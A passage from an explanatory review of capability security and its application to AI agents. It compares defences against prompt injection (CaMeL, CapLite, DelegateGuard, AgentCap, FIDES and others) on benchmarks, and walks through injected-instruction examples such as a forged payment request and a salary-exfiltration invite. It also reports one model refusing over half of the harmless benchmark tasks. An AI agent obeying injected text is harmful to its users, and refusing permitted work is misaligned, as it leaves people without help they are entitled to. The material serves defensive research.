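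Miller and colleagues accept that this attack works if programs can store capabilities wherever they can store data, but most capability systems treat capabilities and data differently. If Bob may read data from the public file but not take capabilities out of it, the attack fails. The object-capability rules also limit how capabilities spread, because Alice can't give Bob anything unless she already has a reference to him.

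The remaining claim was that nobody can revoke a capability. This is literally true, since Bob keeps F, but Alice can end the access that F provides. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that the supposed proofs against capabilities covered only which program holds which reference, and left out what objects do with the messages they receive. The forwarder works by changing that behavior.

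Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, reported that the USENIX Security conference had rejected the paper. In a 2015 mailing-list discussion of Miller and colleagues' arguments, Jerry Leichter praised the work but complained that it "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. His complaint has some merit, because designers do have to build forwarders and separate channels for capabilities. But these extensions had precedents. Redell had described the forwarder in 1974, and the KeyKOS operating system had confined programs in practice.

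### Capsicum

Capsicum adds capabilities to Unix, where a program normally opens files by name with all its user's permissions. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes how the system was built on file descriptors, the numbers a Unix program uses for files it has already opened. A descriptor is already much like a capability, since the operating system keeps the real reference and one program can pass the descriptor to another. But it allows too much, because a program that opened a file only for reading may still be able to change who else can access the file.

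Capsicum wraps a file descriptor in a capability that specifies which of about 60 rights the descriptor carries. A program can make a new capability from an existing one, but only with the same rights or fewer.

The other addition is capability mode. A program in this mode can't open files by their full names or use other system-wide names. It can use only the capabilities it already holds and any that other programs send it. It can't leave the mode, and neither can any program it starts. A capability for a folder lets the program open files inside that folder but not outside it.

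Watson and colleagues tried this on tcpdump, an existing network tool with a history of flaws in the code that interprets incoming data. The tool opens its data source before interpreting the data, so they needed to add only two lines to switch it to capability mode between those steps. They then noticed that it could still read what the user typed, and removed that right with a few more lines.

Protecting Google's Chromium browser with Capsicum took about 100 lines of code, compared with more than 22,000 on Windows. This comparison slightly understates the work Capsicum requires, because Chromium's developers had already divided the browser into separate processes. The compression program gzip had no such division and needed 409 new lines, about 16% of its size. Each run of gzip also took about 2.4 milliseconds longer. Capsicum became part of FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, in version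 9.

### Macaroons

Capsicum relies on the operating system to keep the real references. Services run by different companies don't share an operating system, so they have to send permissions as data, and the receiving service must be able to tell whether the data is genuine. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposes a token for this purpose. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions to it but can't remove any.

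Macaroons use a keyed hash called HMAC, which combines a secret key and a message into a short value. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right value for a message, and the value doesn't reveal the key. A macaroon uses each value as the key to compute the next value.

Suppose a storage service has a secret key K and issues a macaroon with a random identifier n. The macaroon initially gives access to all the stored chunks of data, and its holders then narrow it:

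| What the macaroon allows | How to calculate its signature |
|---|---|
| Everything | s₀ = HMAC(K, n) |
| Any action on chunks 100 to 500 | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "chunks 100 to 500") |
| Reading chunks 100 to 500 | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only") |

The final macaroon contains n, the two restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. When it arrives with a request, the service starts from K, calculates all three values and checks that the last one matches s₂. It then checks that the request obeys both restrictions.

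Someone who deleted "read only" would need s₁ as the new signature, but can't compute it from s₂. Adding another restriction requires only s₂, so a holder can narrow the macaroon without contacting the storage service. With token exchange, the holder must ask an authorization server for a narrower token.

A restriction can also require proof from another service, for example that the user has logged in there as Bob. The proof is itself a macaroon and may be valid for only seconds. The client has to tie each proof to the macaroon it accompanies, because otherwise a malicious service that received Bob's proof could use it with its own macaroon.

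### The costs of using capabilities

With an access list, an administrator can look up a file and see who may open it. In a capability system, that information is spread across everyone who might hold a reference to the file. Capsicum's developers extended a FreeBSD tool to show which capabilities a running program holds, but the tool doesn't list all the programs that can reach a given file. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that Capsicum puts the security policy in each program's code, so there is no separate policy that is easy to inspect. With macaroons, a complete list may not exist, because holders can pass on narrower copies without telling the service.

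This is a disadvantage for a company that has to audit access. But an access list can also be misleading. A list for Tymshare's billing file would have included the compiler, but it wouldn't have shown that any customer could write to the file through the compiler.

Leaks are mainly a problem for capabilities that travel as data. In Capsicum, copying a descriptor's number into an email gives the recipient no access, but a macaroon works for anyone who presents it and meets its restrictions. In slides on the design of macaroons, Birgisson and colleagues criticise cookies for being easy to steal and carrying broad authority. Macaroons can carry narrower authority, but they can still be stolen. A short lifetime, a required network address or a fresh proof of login would make a stolen copy less useful, but someone has to add those restrictions before the theft.

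Macaroons have other practical drawbacks. Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because anyone with the verification key could also create new ones. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons, and calls the most common software library "quirky".

Existing software is often a bigger obstacle, because much of it is written to open whatever it needs by name. After tcpdump entered capability mode, it could no longer look up domain names, because a standard library tried to open a configuration file at that point, so the developers had to switch to a different lookup service. With gzip, they forgot to pass the chosen compression level to the new, restricted process, and noticed only because the program ran suspiciously fast. Watson and colleagues consider this kind of programming difficulty the largest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches.

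Hardy was sceptical of adding capabilities to traditional systems because, in some earlier attempts, the combined disadvantages had outweighed the benefits. Capsicum is a more encouraging example, at least for programs like tcpdump that can open what they need before the risky work begins.

Developers can also repair an access-list system without replacing it. Tymshare's new system call let the compiler choose between its own authority and the customer's, and Amazon's external ID lets a firm show which customer it is working for. For a program with only two sources of authority, a repair like this may take less work than a redesign. But developers have to remember to use it everywhere, because wherever they forget, an ambient permission may let the wrong request succeed. In a capability system, a request without a capability fails, so the mistake is more likely to break a feature than to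 create a security hole.

### Choosing the wrong capability

Making a program choose which permission to use doesn't ensure that it chooses correctly. Miller and colleagues say that removing ambient authority "doesn't guarantee" that deputies will never be confused. They compare a careless deputy to someone who tries every key on a ring until the door opens. To be safe, a deputy has to keep track of who gave it each permission and for what purpose.

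Macaroons can still allow a confused deputy because a request names the data separately from the macaroon that authorizes access to it. If a program holds several macaroons and a customer names a chunk of data, the program could attach whichever macaroon grants access. In the object-capability model, the customer would have to supply a reference to the data that also carries the permission to access it.

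Even then, capabilities can't prevent every confused deputy attack, as Rajani and colleagues proved. They stop many attacks in which the attacker explicitly designates the resource, as with the billing file, but an attacker can also influence the choice indirectly. Suppose the compiler holds its own capabilities for five files, and a customer enters a number from one to five to select one. The customer hands over no reference but still decides which file the compiler overwrites.

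Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which capabilities prevent all confused deputy attacks, but these would make their language useless for almost any practical purpose. They propose tracking provenance instead, by recording whose input influenced each value. The most complete version also records whose input influenced which part of the program ran, and it rules out the attacks while allowing more programs than the restrictions do.

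Requests that indirectly determine which capabilities are used are a particular problem for agents, because people usually describe what they want in ordinary language. An outsider can email a request for a confidential file without supplying a capability for it. If the agent holds capabilities for all its user's files and for sending mail, it can find the file that fits the description and send it. The agent uses only genuine capabilities, but the outsider has decided how it uses them. An agent that keeps all its capabilities together is little safer than one with ambient authority.

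A capability system helps when the agent acts on each request with only the capabilities that came with it. The user's request might come with a capability for one project folder, while the outsider's email would come with none. This is close to Willison's proposal to reduce a model's permissions when it reads a stranger's text. A company could enforce part of this outside the model by starting a separate agent for each request and giving it only that request's capabilities.

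Some requests, however, need a risky combination of capabilities, such as answering a customer's email using a confidential file. The employee then grants all the capabilities with the request, and the customer's text can still influence what the agent writes in the reply.

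## How well do capability designs for AI agents work in tests?

Even when an agent holds only the capabilities its task needs, untrusted text can still determine how it uses them. Researchers who have adapted capabilities to language models therefore usually also control what that text can influence. The best-known design is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

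### Planning before reading

CaMeL divides an agent's work between two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up that adds ways of verifying plans in advance, describes the arrangement. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be sent to a named colleague:

1. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result.
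2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the summary, the interpreter gives the notes to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. It stores the answer as a value in the program, and the planning model never reads it.
4. The interpreter keeps labels on every value, recording where it came from and what may be done with it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid sending private data to someone who isn't entitled to read it.

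Hostile text in the notes can make the summary false, but it can't add a second email because the planning model finished the program before the system opened the notes. If the program branches on the contents of the notes, the text can still influence which branch runs.

CaMeL's designers call the labels capabilities, but unlike capabilities in Hardy's sense, the labels don't give the program that holds them access to anything. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) groups CaMeL with information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. In that respect, CaMeL is closer to the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues proposed for cases where capabilities alone fail.

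### What AgentDojo measures

Most tests of these designs use *AgentDojo*, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced a year before CaMeL. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. An agent gets 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. To attack the agent, the benchmark plants an instruction in data the agent will read, such as an instruction to send money to the attacker. The original version had 629 pairs of a task and an attack goal, and most of the tests below use a version with 949.

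The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker's goal is met. Ordinary code checks the results, mainly by inspecting the final state of the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use another model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

They also warn that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one attack but fails against others. A score of zero therefore means more when there is also reason to expect the defence to hold against untried attacks.

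### CaMeL's results with small models

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) has the widest comparison, testing several defences on 15 models that anyone can download. Thirteen of the models were small, with 12 billion parameters or fewer. The defences included Progent, which has a model write rules for each task, and CapLite, the paper's own design.

| Defence | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per run |
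|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

(CaMeL and CapLite appear to do slightly better under attack because the two columns weight the tasks differently. A task paired with more attack goals counts more often in the second.)

CaMeL stopped almost all attacks, and 17 of the 20 that succeeded were against a single small model. But it completed fewer than half as many tasks as an undefended agent, mainly because small models are bad at writing the programs it needs. With one model, 68% of runs never produced a working program. The software prompts the model to repair a broken program up to ten times, which helps explain the high token count. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the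 model's instructions.

CaMeL tends to fail safely, because a program that doesn't run can't send emails. A company using a small model would be well protected, but its agent would often do nothing.

### Stronger models, and agents that call other agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with larger models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. The researchers first had to describe the results each tool returns, because the planning model writes code to handle those results before seeing any.

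Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in the protection, an instance of pattern C, where one agent passes on a request without its original limits. A coordinating agent may receive data from one agent and include it in a written request to another. The receiving agent treats the whole request as its user's instruction, so its planning model reads the outside text that CaMeL was supposed to keep away from it. The system as a whole then breaks CaMeL's rules even though each agent follows them. They proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, this gap exists in any such hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one tool that returns untrusted data.

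The repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data to the next agent separately. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's result, and the data keeps its labels when it is sent. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points.

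The researchers ran CaMeL without any data policies, so these figures show whether outside text could change the agents' steps but not whether the label checks would prevent leaks. AgentDojo's attacks are also getting old, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

### Two narrower successors

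CapLite gives up some of CaMeL's flexibility so that small models can use it. Before the model reads any outside data, it lists the actions that will change something, and nothing can be added to the list later. Ordinary code then checks every value that determines whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. The value must appear in the user's request, or the user must confirm it.

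None of the attacks got past this check, which follows from its design. In a test with eight of the models, removing the check let 106 of 7,432 attacks through but raised task completion by 5.6 points when there was no attack. Some tasks had failed under the check because a legitimate value appeared only in outside data. Small models often left a necessary action out of the plan, a larger problem that accounted for 43% of CapLite's failures when there was no attack.

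*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a capability design for coding agents that divide a repair among several sub-agents. Before any agent opens a file, a model uses the developer's request and the list of file names to predict which files and commands the whole job will need. Each sub-agent then gets only part of that access. A sub-agent that runs the tests can't edit source code, so a hostile instruction in the test output can't get it to insert a back door.

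The attacker's action ran in 3 of 75 trials with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under three broader arrangements. CapScope completed 68 repairs and the others 68 to 72, so the protection had little effect on repairs in these trials. The trials used only five Python tasks. Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope isn't an object-capability system, because the model still names files and commands as text and a separate table determines whether they are allowed.

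### DelegateGuard

Suppose an agent summarising a confidential contract hands the formatting to a second agent. The second agent needs the text and a way to return it, but it may also inherit the first agent's other tools. In *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, October 2026), the second agent instead gets a capability for the formatting job.

Each capability records who holds it, its purpose, the labels of the data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times agents may delegate it. A trusted component called the adapter creates the first capability from the user's task. An agent can pass on a narrower capability but never a broader one. A program outside the models checks each proposed action against all the capability's limits. It also checks that nobody has revoked the capability or any capability it came from, so cancelling a task disables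 every agent working on it.

The attackers could put instructions in tool results, shared memory or messages between agents. They aimed to send data to an unapproved destination, create an agent with broader permissions, or act after the user had cancelled the task. Combining these three channels and three aims with five office workflows gave 45 attacks, each with a harmless counterpart. DelegateGuard blocked all the attacks and allowed all the counterparts. Tran-Truong and colleagues describe this only as a check that the software follows its specification, since every attack involved an action the rules forbid.

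The tests with real models are more informative. Of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B attempted the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. In longer conversations, where Qwen could revise its plan after a refusal, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and 9 of 45 with DelegateGuard. Those nine leaks were all in the code-review workflow, where the agent was supposed to post a comment that outsiders could read. All 45 harmless runs finished.

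Another test ran the workflows with scripted agents and compared DelegateGuard with other defences:

| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked data | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| List of permitted destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Labels restricting where data may go | 20% | 100% |
| Blocking any output that contains the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

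By this measure, DelegateGuard was no better than a simple list of permitted destinations. In ten further attacks, an agent either kept working after the task was cancelled or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list allowed them all. DelegateGuard is therefore most useful where tasks are often cancelled, or where several kinds of data go through the same tools.

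Each permission check took about one to two microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model needs to respond. That figure excludes the work of labelling data and routing every action through the program.

### Why a permitted destination can still leak

The code-review leaks illustrate a more general limit, which Tran-Truong and colleagues state as Proposition 1. If a monitor ignores what a message contains and how much data it carries, there is always some way to get a secret past it to any permitted destination that outsiders can see.

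The proof uses the example of a review agent that is allowed to post comments about an unpublished software flaw. One comment suggests a small correction, and another gives full instructions for exploiting the flaw. Both have the same sender, purpose, data label, operation and destination. A monitor that checks only those facts must make the same decision about both, so it can't block the dangerous comment without also blocking the useful one.

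The argument depends on the two messages having the same label. If trusted software labelled data reliably, a monitor could still block an unrelated secret whose label wasn't permitted at that destination. In DelegateGuard's design, the software that connects agents to data applies the labels, but the test of its limits assumed that a compromised agent could leave a label off. Reliable labels would therefore prevent some of these leaks, but not those where the agent is supposed to disclose part of the sensitive material, such as when an assistant answers a customer's question from a confidential file.

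The researchers tested three more workflows with publicly visible destinations to see whether code review was a special case, and 36 of 84 attacks leaked data. No attacks leaked data when they treated every legitimate destination as internal. They recommend combining capabilities with a content check, but the crude one in their comparison blocked most of the legitimate work.

### AgentCap

In November, *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) described AgentCap, a system that issues a new capability for each approved tool call. The model proposes a call and declares what the call is for. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, decides whether to issue a signed token for that action, resource and session. A separate gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

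In the example policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds, works once, and requires the agent to already hold a valid token for checking the balance. The recipient must also be supported by a trusted source, such as the user's request, so an account number that appears only in an injected transaction record doesn't qualify. Other rules can prevent an agent from holding two dangerous permissions at once. An agent can delegate a token only within its session, and the delegated token can't have more time or uses left than the agent's own.

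AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent and lowers it after a refusal or a suspicious result. With the default settings, an agent loses all its permissions after three such events in a row. This would stop an attacker from probing for gaps, but one who only wanted to disrupt the agent might be able to disable it by provoking refusals.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the design on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, with 1,054 attacks. The baseline in each case was the same agent without AgentCap:

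| Benchmark and model | Attack success, before → after | Tasks completed under attack, before → after | Loss of completed tasks without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

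These completion rates are better than CaMeL's in the other studies, though the models and conditions differ. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o were only meant to get particular text into the answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used a value the policy didn't protect, or one from a field nobody had marked as untrusted. Issuing a token, checking one, and checking a chain of three delegations each took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

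The token is a capability in the usual sense, but the policy engine probably stops most injections, because a hijacked model can request a token just as it would have requested the tool. The engine has to deny that request, much as ScopeGate blocks a payment to an unapproved account. The token matters more when agents delegate work. In separate tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated permissions or reuse them in another session.

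The results are promising but early, because each benchmark condition was run only once and no attacker adapted to the defence. The researchers finalized the policies before the tests, but the policies were written with access to the benchmark's tools and task descriptions. A real company would have to write its policy before knowing everything its employees might ask an agent to do.

### Progent, MiniScope and FIDES

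Some related systems aim for the same narrow permissions without using capabilities in the strict sense. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy system in which a model writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which values, and updates them as the agent gets more information. A solver, a program that works out logical consequences, determines whether each update narrows or expands the permissions. Narrowing takes effect automatically, while an expansion needs approval.

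With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test automatically approved every expansion of permissions. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared it with AgentCap, attack success rates were similar, but agents completed 59.64% of tasks under attack with Progent and 74.88% with AgentCap. Progent's rules often blocked legitimate values that the model hadn't allowed for. The comparison favours AgentCap somewhat, because people had written its policies while a model had to generate Progent's during each task.

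MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) limits what agents can do in users' accounts by narrowing the agents' OAuth scopes. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope records which scopes include others, then calculates the sufficient set that minimises a cost function. The paper criticises MiniScope for not discussing whether there is only one best answer. Two sets of scopes may each be enough for a task without either containing the other, in which case "least privilege" doesn't determine which to grant.

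*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft information-flow system that labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. FIDES hides untrusted data from the planning model by storing it in a variable, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the model reads the data, FIDES treats everything the model does afterwards as influenced by an untrusted source, and the policy may block the model's next action.

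With the policy checks on, no attack really succeeded against FIDES in AgentDojo, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent. With GPT-4o, the main model tested, task completion without an attack fell sharply, from 75% to 59% on workspace tasks and from 98.8% to 52.5% on banking tasks. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, did better with the same design.

### Tasks that outside text should steer

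Much of the loss in banking was intentional. A typical task tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as the details of a payment. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right steps depend on what the agent reads. The steps depend on it in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but in only 5% of the workspace tasks. A strict design could therefore do much worse in a particular job than its average over the whole benchmark.

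One compromise is to let outside text affect the agent's plan only through the answer to a narrow question. If a user asks the agent to schedule any meeting requested by email, the quarantined model checks the email for a request and can return only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planning model creates an event and the quarantined model fills in the details. An attacker could still put a false meeting in the calendar but couldn't turn the task into a payment. FIDES supports such restricted answers, but Costa and colleagues left them out of the version they tested, so the scores don't show how much these answers would help.

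This compromise works only if the developer or the planning model can foresee the possible actions. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email. Progent first permits only the search for that email, then has to expand the permissions once the agent has read it. An injected instruction in a later message would lead to the same kind of request for expansion, so someone has to decide which request is legitimate.

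AgentDojo isn't well suited to measuring this problem. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, includes helpful third-party instructions and longer tasks that require changes of plan. A defence that ignores all outside instructions should do worse there.

### Who writes the policies

Every design needs someone to decide what a task may do. Having the agent's own model write the rules saves work, but in tests by Xu and colleagues, model-written rules for Progent let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. Depending on the model, the same rules also blocked between 25% and 77% of the agent's attempted changes under attack. Larger models didn't reliably write better rules. These models were much weaker than today's best, so the problem may be smaller for companies that use leading models.

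People also make mistakes when they write policies. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary external destination to DelegateGuard's initial permissions, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, because the software correctly enforced a bad policy. Other errors blocked all the legitimate work, which makes them easy to notice. AgentCap includes a tool that checks a policy for such problems before it goes into use. The tool showed that one customer-service policy would never let any agent delete a customer record, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded.

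Labeling data also takes work. In their test, Costa and colleagues labeled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company doesn't know which fields future attacks will use, so it would have to judge each data source itself. Marking every email as untrusted is safe, but then the agent can't tell a genuine password-reset link from a forged one, which is why FIDES failed one of the workspace tasks.

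### Approval requests

Several of these systems prompt the user for decisions they can't make automatically. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. If the agent updates its policy after every tool call, that is about six approval requests per hundred calls. This seems manageable for someone supervising one agent, but less so for someone supervising twenty.

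Careful human review reduced Progent's attack success rate to zero, but that depends on the reviewer paying attention, which the testers in the Claude Code study rarely did. Costa and colleagues also warn of confirmation fatigue, though they didn't measure it. With automatic approval, which simulates a user who accepts everything, Progent's attack success rate was 1.0%. This suggests that most of its protection on this benchmark didn't depend on the user.

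CapLite has the opposite problem, since its testers never answered its questions and counted each one as a failure. With a cooperative user, some of those tasks would have succeeded, but with more interruptions. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of least-privilege systems should report wrongly refused actions, the burden on users and delays as well as blocked attacks, but the field has no agreed way of doing this. Without one, a design can look better than its rivals partly because of which drawbacks its designers chose to measure.

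### Use in products

These tests used research software, so they don't show that vendors have adopted the designs. The Progent tests came closest to ordinary products. Shi and colleagues attached Progent to LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the coding agent OpenHands, and the attack success rate fell to around 1%. With OpenHands, they only had to redirect the agent's connections through Progent, although this method can't control tools built into the agent. AgentCap also sits between an agent and its MCP servers. A company could try either approach without rebuilding its agent, whereas CaMeL replaces the way the agent plans.

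The default settings of common toolkits suggest that capability designs were not widely adopted by mid-2026. None of the products that Mellafe Zuvic audited checked each call against the agent's permissions by default, but the audit didn't cover how many developers had added such a check themselves.

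## How do the three approaches handle the same task?

The September 2026 review by Surapani and colleagues includes a short example in which a user asks an assistant agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The assistant passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out that its own task was limited to reading. The finance agent calls the payment service with valid credentials, and the payment goes through. The payment service receives the calling agent's identity, but no indication that a stranger's email prompted the call.

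The example combines patterns B and C, because an outsider's text steers the first agent and the second agent never receives the limits of the original request. Three programs could refuse to act: the mail server when the assistant opens the inbox, the finance agent when it gets the request, and the payment service. Surapani and colleagues follow the example only through a system without the right checks, so the outcomes under each approach are inferred from how that approach works.

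### Checking where requests come from

Suppose all these programs run on the company's internal network and accept any request from it. The mail server receives a request from an internal address and opens the inbox, as it should. The finance agent accepts the request it receives because that also comes from an internal address. The payment service then accepts the finance agent's request because of the agent's address, and the payment goes through.

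Each check uses only an address, which would be the same if the user had asked for the payment. The company could let only the finance agent's machine contact the payment service. That would stop the assistant from paying directly, but this payment would still go through because the request arrives through the finance agent. Cutting the connection between the two agents would stop the payment, but it would also stop the assistant from asking whether an invoice had been paid.

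### Checking who is asking

Now suppose each agent has its own account. The mail server checks that the assistant's account may read the inbox. The finance agent checks that the request comes from an agent it is supposed to work with. The payment service checks that the finance agent's role includes making payments, and the payment goes through. The log now names the finance agent and not just a machine.

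The outcome can change if the request carries the user's identity and the payment service allows only what both the user and the finance agent may do. If the user is an analyst with no right to make payments, the service refuses the payment. But a bookkeeper, the person most likely to ask for a summary of invoices, pays suppliers every day, so both the user and the agent have permission and the payment goes through.

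Checking the assistant's permissions as well would protect the bookkeeper, as long as the assistant's account can't make payments. But then the assistant could never arrange a payment the bookkeeper wanted. With token exchange, the company would also have to apply this limit when it issues the finance agent's token.

More detailed tokens are another option. Rich Authorization Requests, a published extension to OAuth, lets software request permission for a particular transaction, such as one payment of a stated amount. A token like that is close to a capability. However, Surapani and colleagues point out that the services involved have to agree on what its fields mean, and that no standard defines how to translate a user's sentence into those fields.

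### Passing a capability with the task

In a capability design, the user's request comes with a capability to read the inbox and nothing else. The mail server checks that capability and opens the inbox. Suppose the assistant also has a reference to the finance agent, so it can ask about past payments. When the assistant passes on the hostile request, the finance agent looks for a capability that covers the payment. The assistant has none to send, so the finance agent refuses and never calls the payment service. The same happens when the user is the bookkeeper, because the bookkeeper's right to make payments wasn't included in this task.

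The finance agent must also be careful with its own permissions. If it holds a general capability to pay from the company's account and uses that capability for any request that sounds reasonable, it is in the same position as Tymshare's compiler. Surapani and colleagues write that the confused deputy "cannot arise" under strict object-capability rules, but that claim is too strong because Rajani and colleagues proved that there are exceptions.

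A person or a model also has to turn "summarise my invoices" into a read-only capability. Surapani and colleagues consider it circular for a model to do this, because the model would be writing the policy that is supposed to restrain it, and a manipulated prompt could make that policy too permissive. The danger is smaller here because the system can fix the capability before the assistant opens any email.

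The protection is much weaker if the user asks the assistant to pay every invoice that is due. The request then has to carry a capability to make payments, and the assistant could pay a forged invoice unless that capability limits the recipients and amounts.

### Identity checks and capabilities together

Surapani and colleagues recommend a hybrid. Roles set the broad limits on what an account may do, and capabilities narrow what one agent hands to another. Labels on data keep outside text from triggering sensitive actions.

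In the invoice example, the finance agent would still refuse because the assistant has no payment capability. If someone gives the analyst's assistant a payment capability by mistake, the payment service checks the analyst's identity and refuses because the analyst isn't allowed to make payments. If an attacker copies a capability and presents it from another account, the service can also reject it, provided the capability names its holder. The log can show the user, both agents and the permission they relied on.

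The review works through a combined system of this kind with a calendar assistant. The user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email salary information to an outside address:

1. The system gives the assistant permission to read that week's calendar.
2. The assistant asks for the meetings, and the check allows it.
3. The invitations arrive, and the system labels their text as untrusted.
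4. The assistant tries to look up the salary. The check refuses because the lookup is outside the task and the idea for it came from untrusted text.
5. The assistant tries to send the email, and the check refuses for the same reasons.
6. The system records what happened, including the rule it applied, and links the record to the user's session.
7. The user sees the refusal and can confirm it, approve the action once or narrow the permission.

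The check doesn't need to recognise the invitation as hostile. If the user had asked only for a summary, it would block a payment prompted by an email for the same two reasons. The user didn't request the payment, and the account number came from outside text. If the user had asked the assistant to pay the invoices, the check would still block genuine payments, because their account numbers also come from outside text. To allow them, the company would need a list of approved suppliers or a person to confirm each new one.

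The last step relies on the user's judgment, and users judged poorly in the Claude Code study. Surapani and colleagues want systems to ask only about actions with serious consequences, such as payments and deletions, and to show the values involved and which sources influenced the request. A bookkeeper who sees that an unknown sender suggested a payment is more likely to refuse it than one who sees only "Allow this action?"

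### Where the check sits

The result also depends on where the company puts the check. In the calendar example, a check next to the model can read the email's recipient but can't trace what prompted the email unless other software supplies that history. It also misses calls that another agent makes directly. A wrapper around the email tool can block all outside recipients, but it can't distinguish this message from one the user wanted. A check at the email service receives a valid token and an outside address, so it has to allow all such messages or none.

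Software that coordinates the whole task can make the right decision because it has the history. But if an agent bypasses that software, only a check at the service itself can stop the message. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places.

### The review's method and its five layers

Surapani and colleagues searched mainly for work from 2023 to 2026 and kept 89 of about 180 candidates, leaving out vendor marketing. They call the result a structured narrative review, meaning they followed stated search rules but don't claim to have found everything. Many of the 89 are preprints, and the descriptions of standards date from August 16, 2026.

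They arrange the principals in an agent system in five layers, numbered from 0 to 4:

- **Layer 0:** the people who use the agent or whose data it handles.
- **Layer 1:** the organisation that runs it.
- **Layer 2:** the main agent, which plans the task.
- **Layer 3:** the agents to which it delegates work.
- **Layer 4:** the tools and services that carry out the actions.

Permission should start with a person at layer 0 and only get narrower on the way down. Layer 4 causes the difficulty, because a service there can also supply text. In the invoice example, the assistant has permission to read the inbox, and the hostile request comes from that same inbox. Surapani and colleagues therefore want a system to record who gave permission to whom and, separately, where each piece of information came from. A check that has only the first record can't distinguish the bookkeeper's request from the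 stranger's.

### Seven requirements and two main gaps

The review proposes seven requirements for a secure system:

1. **Attribution:** an investigator can trace each tool call through all the agents to a person.
2. **Explicit delegation:** permissions passed to an agent state the allowed actions, resources, recipients, purpose and time.
3. **Attenuation:** no agent passes on more than it received.
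4. **Aggregation bounds:** the task limits what an agent may learn by combining sources.
5. **Limited duration:** permission ends when the task ends or the user cancels it, even if a token hasn't expired.
6. **Enforcement at run time:** software independent of the model checks each call before it takes effect.
7. **Audit:** the records resist tampering and are complete enough to reconstruct what happened.

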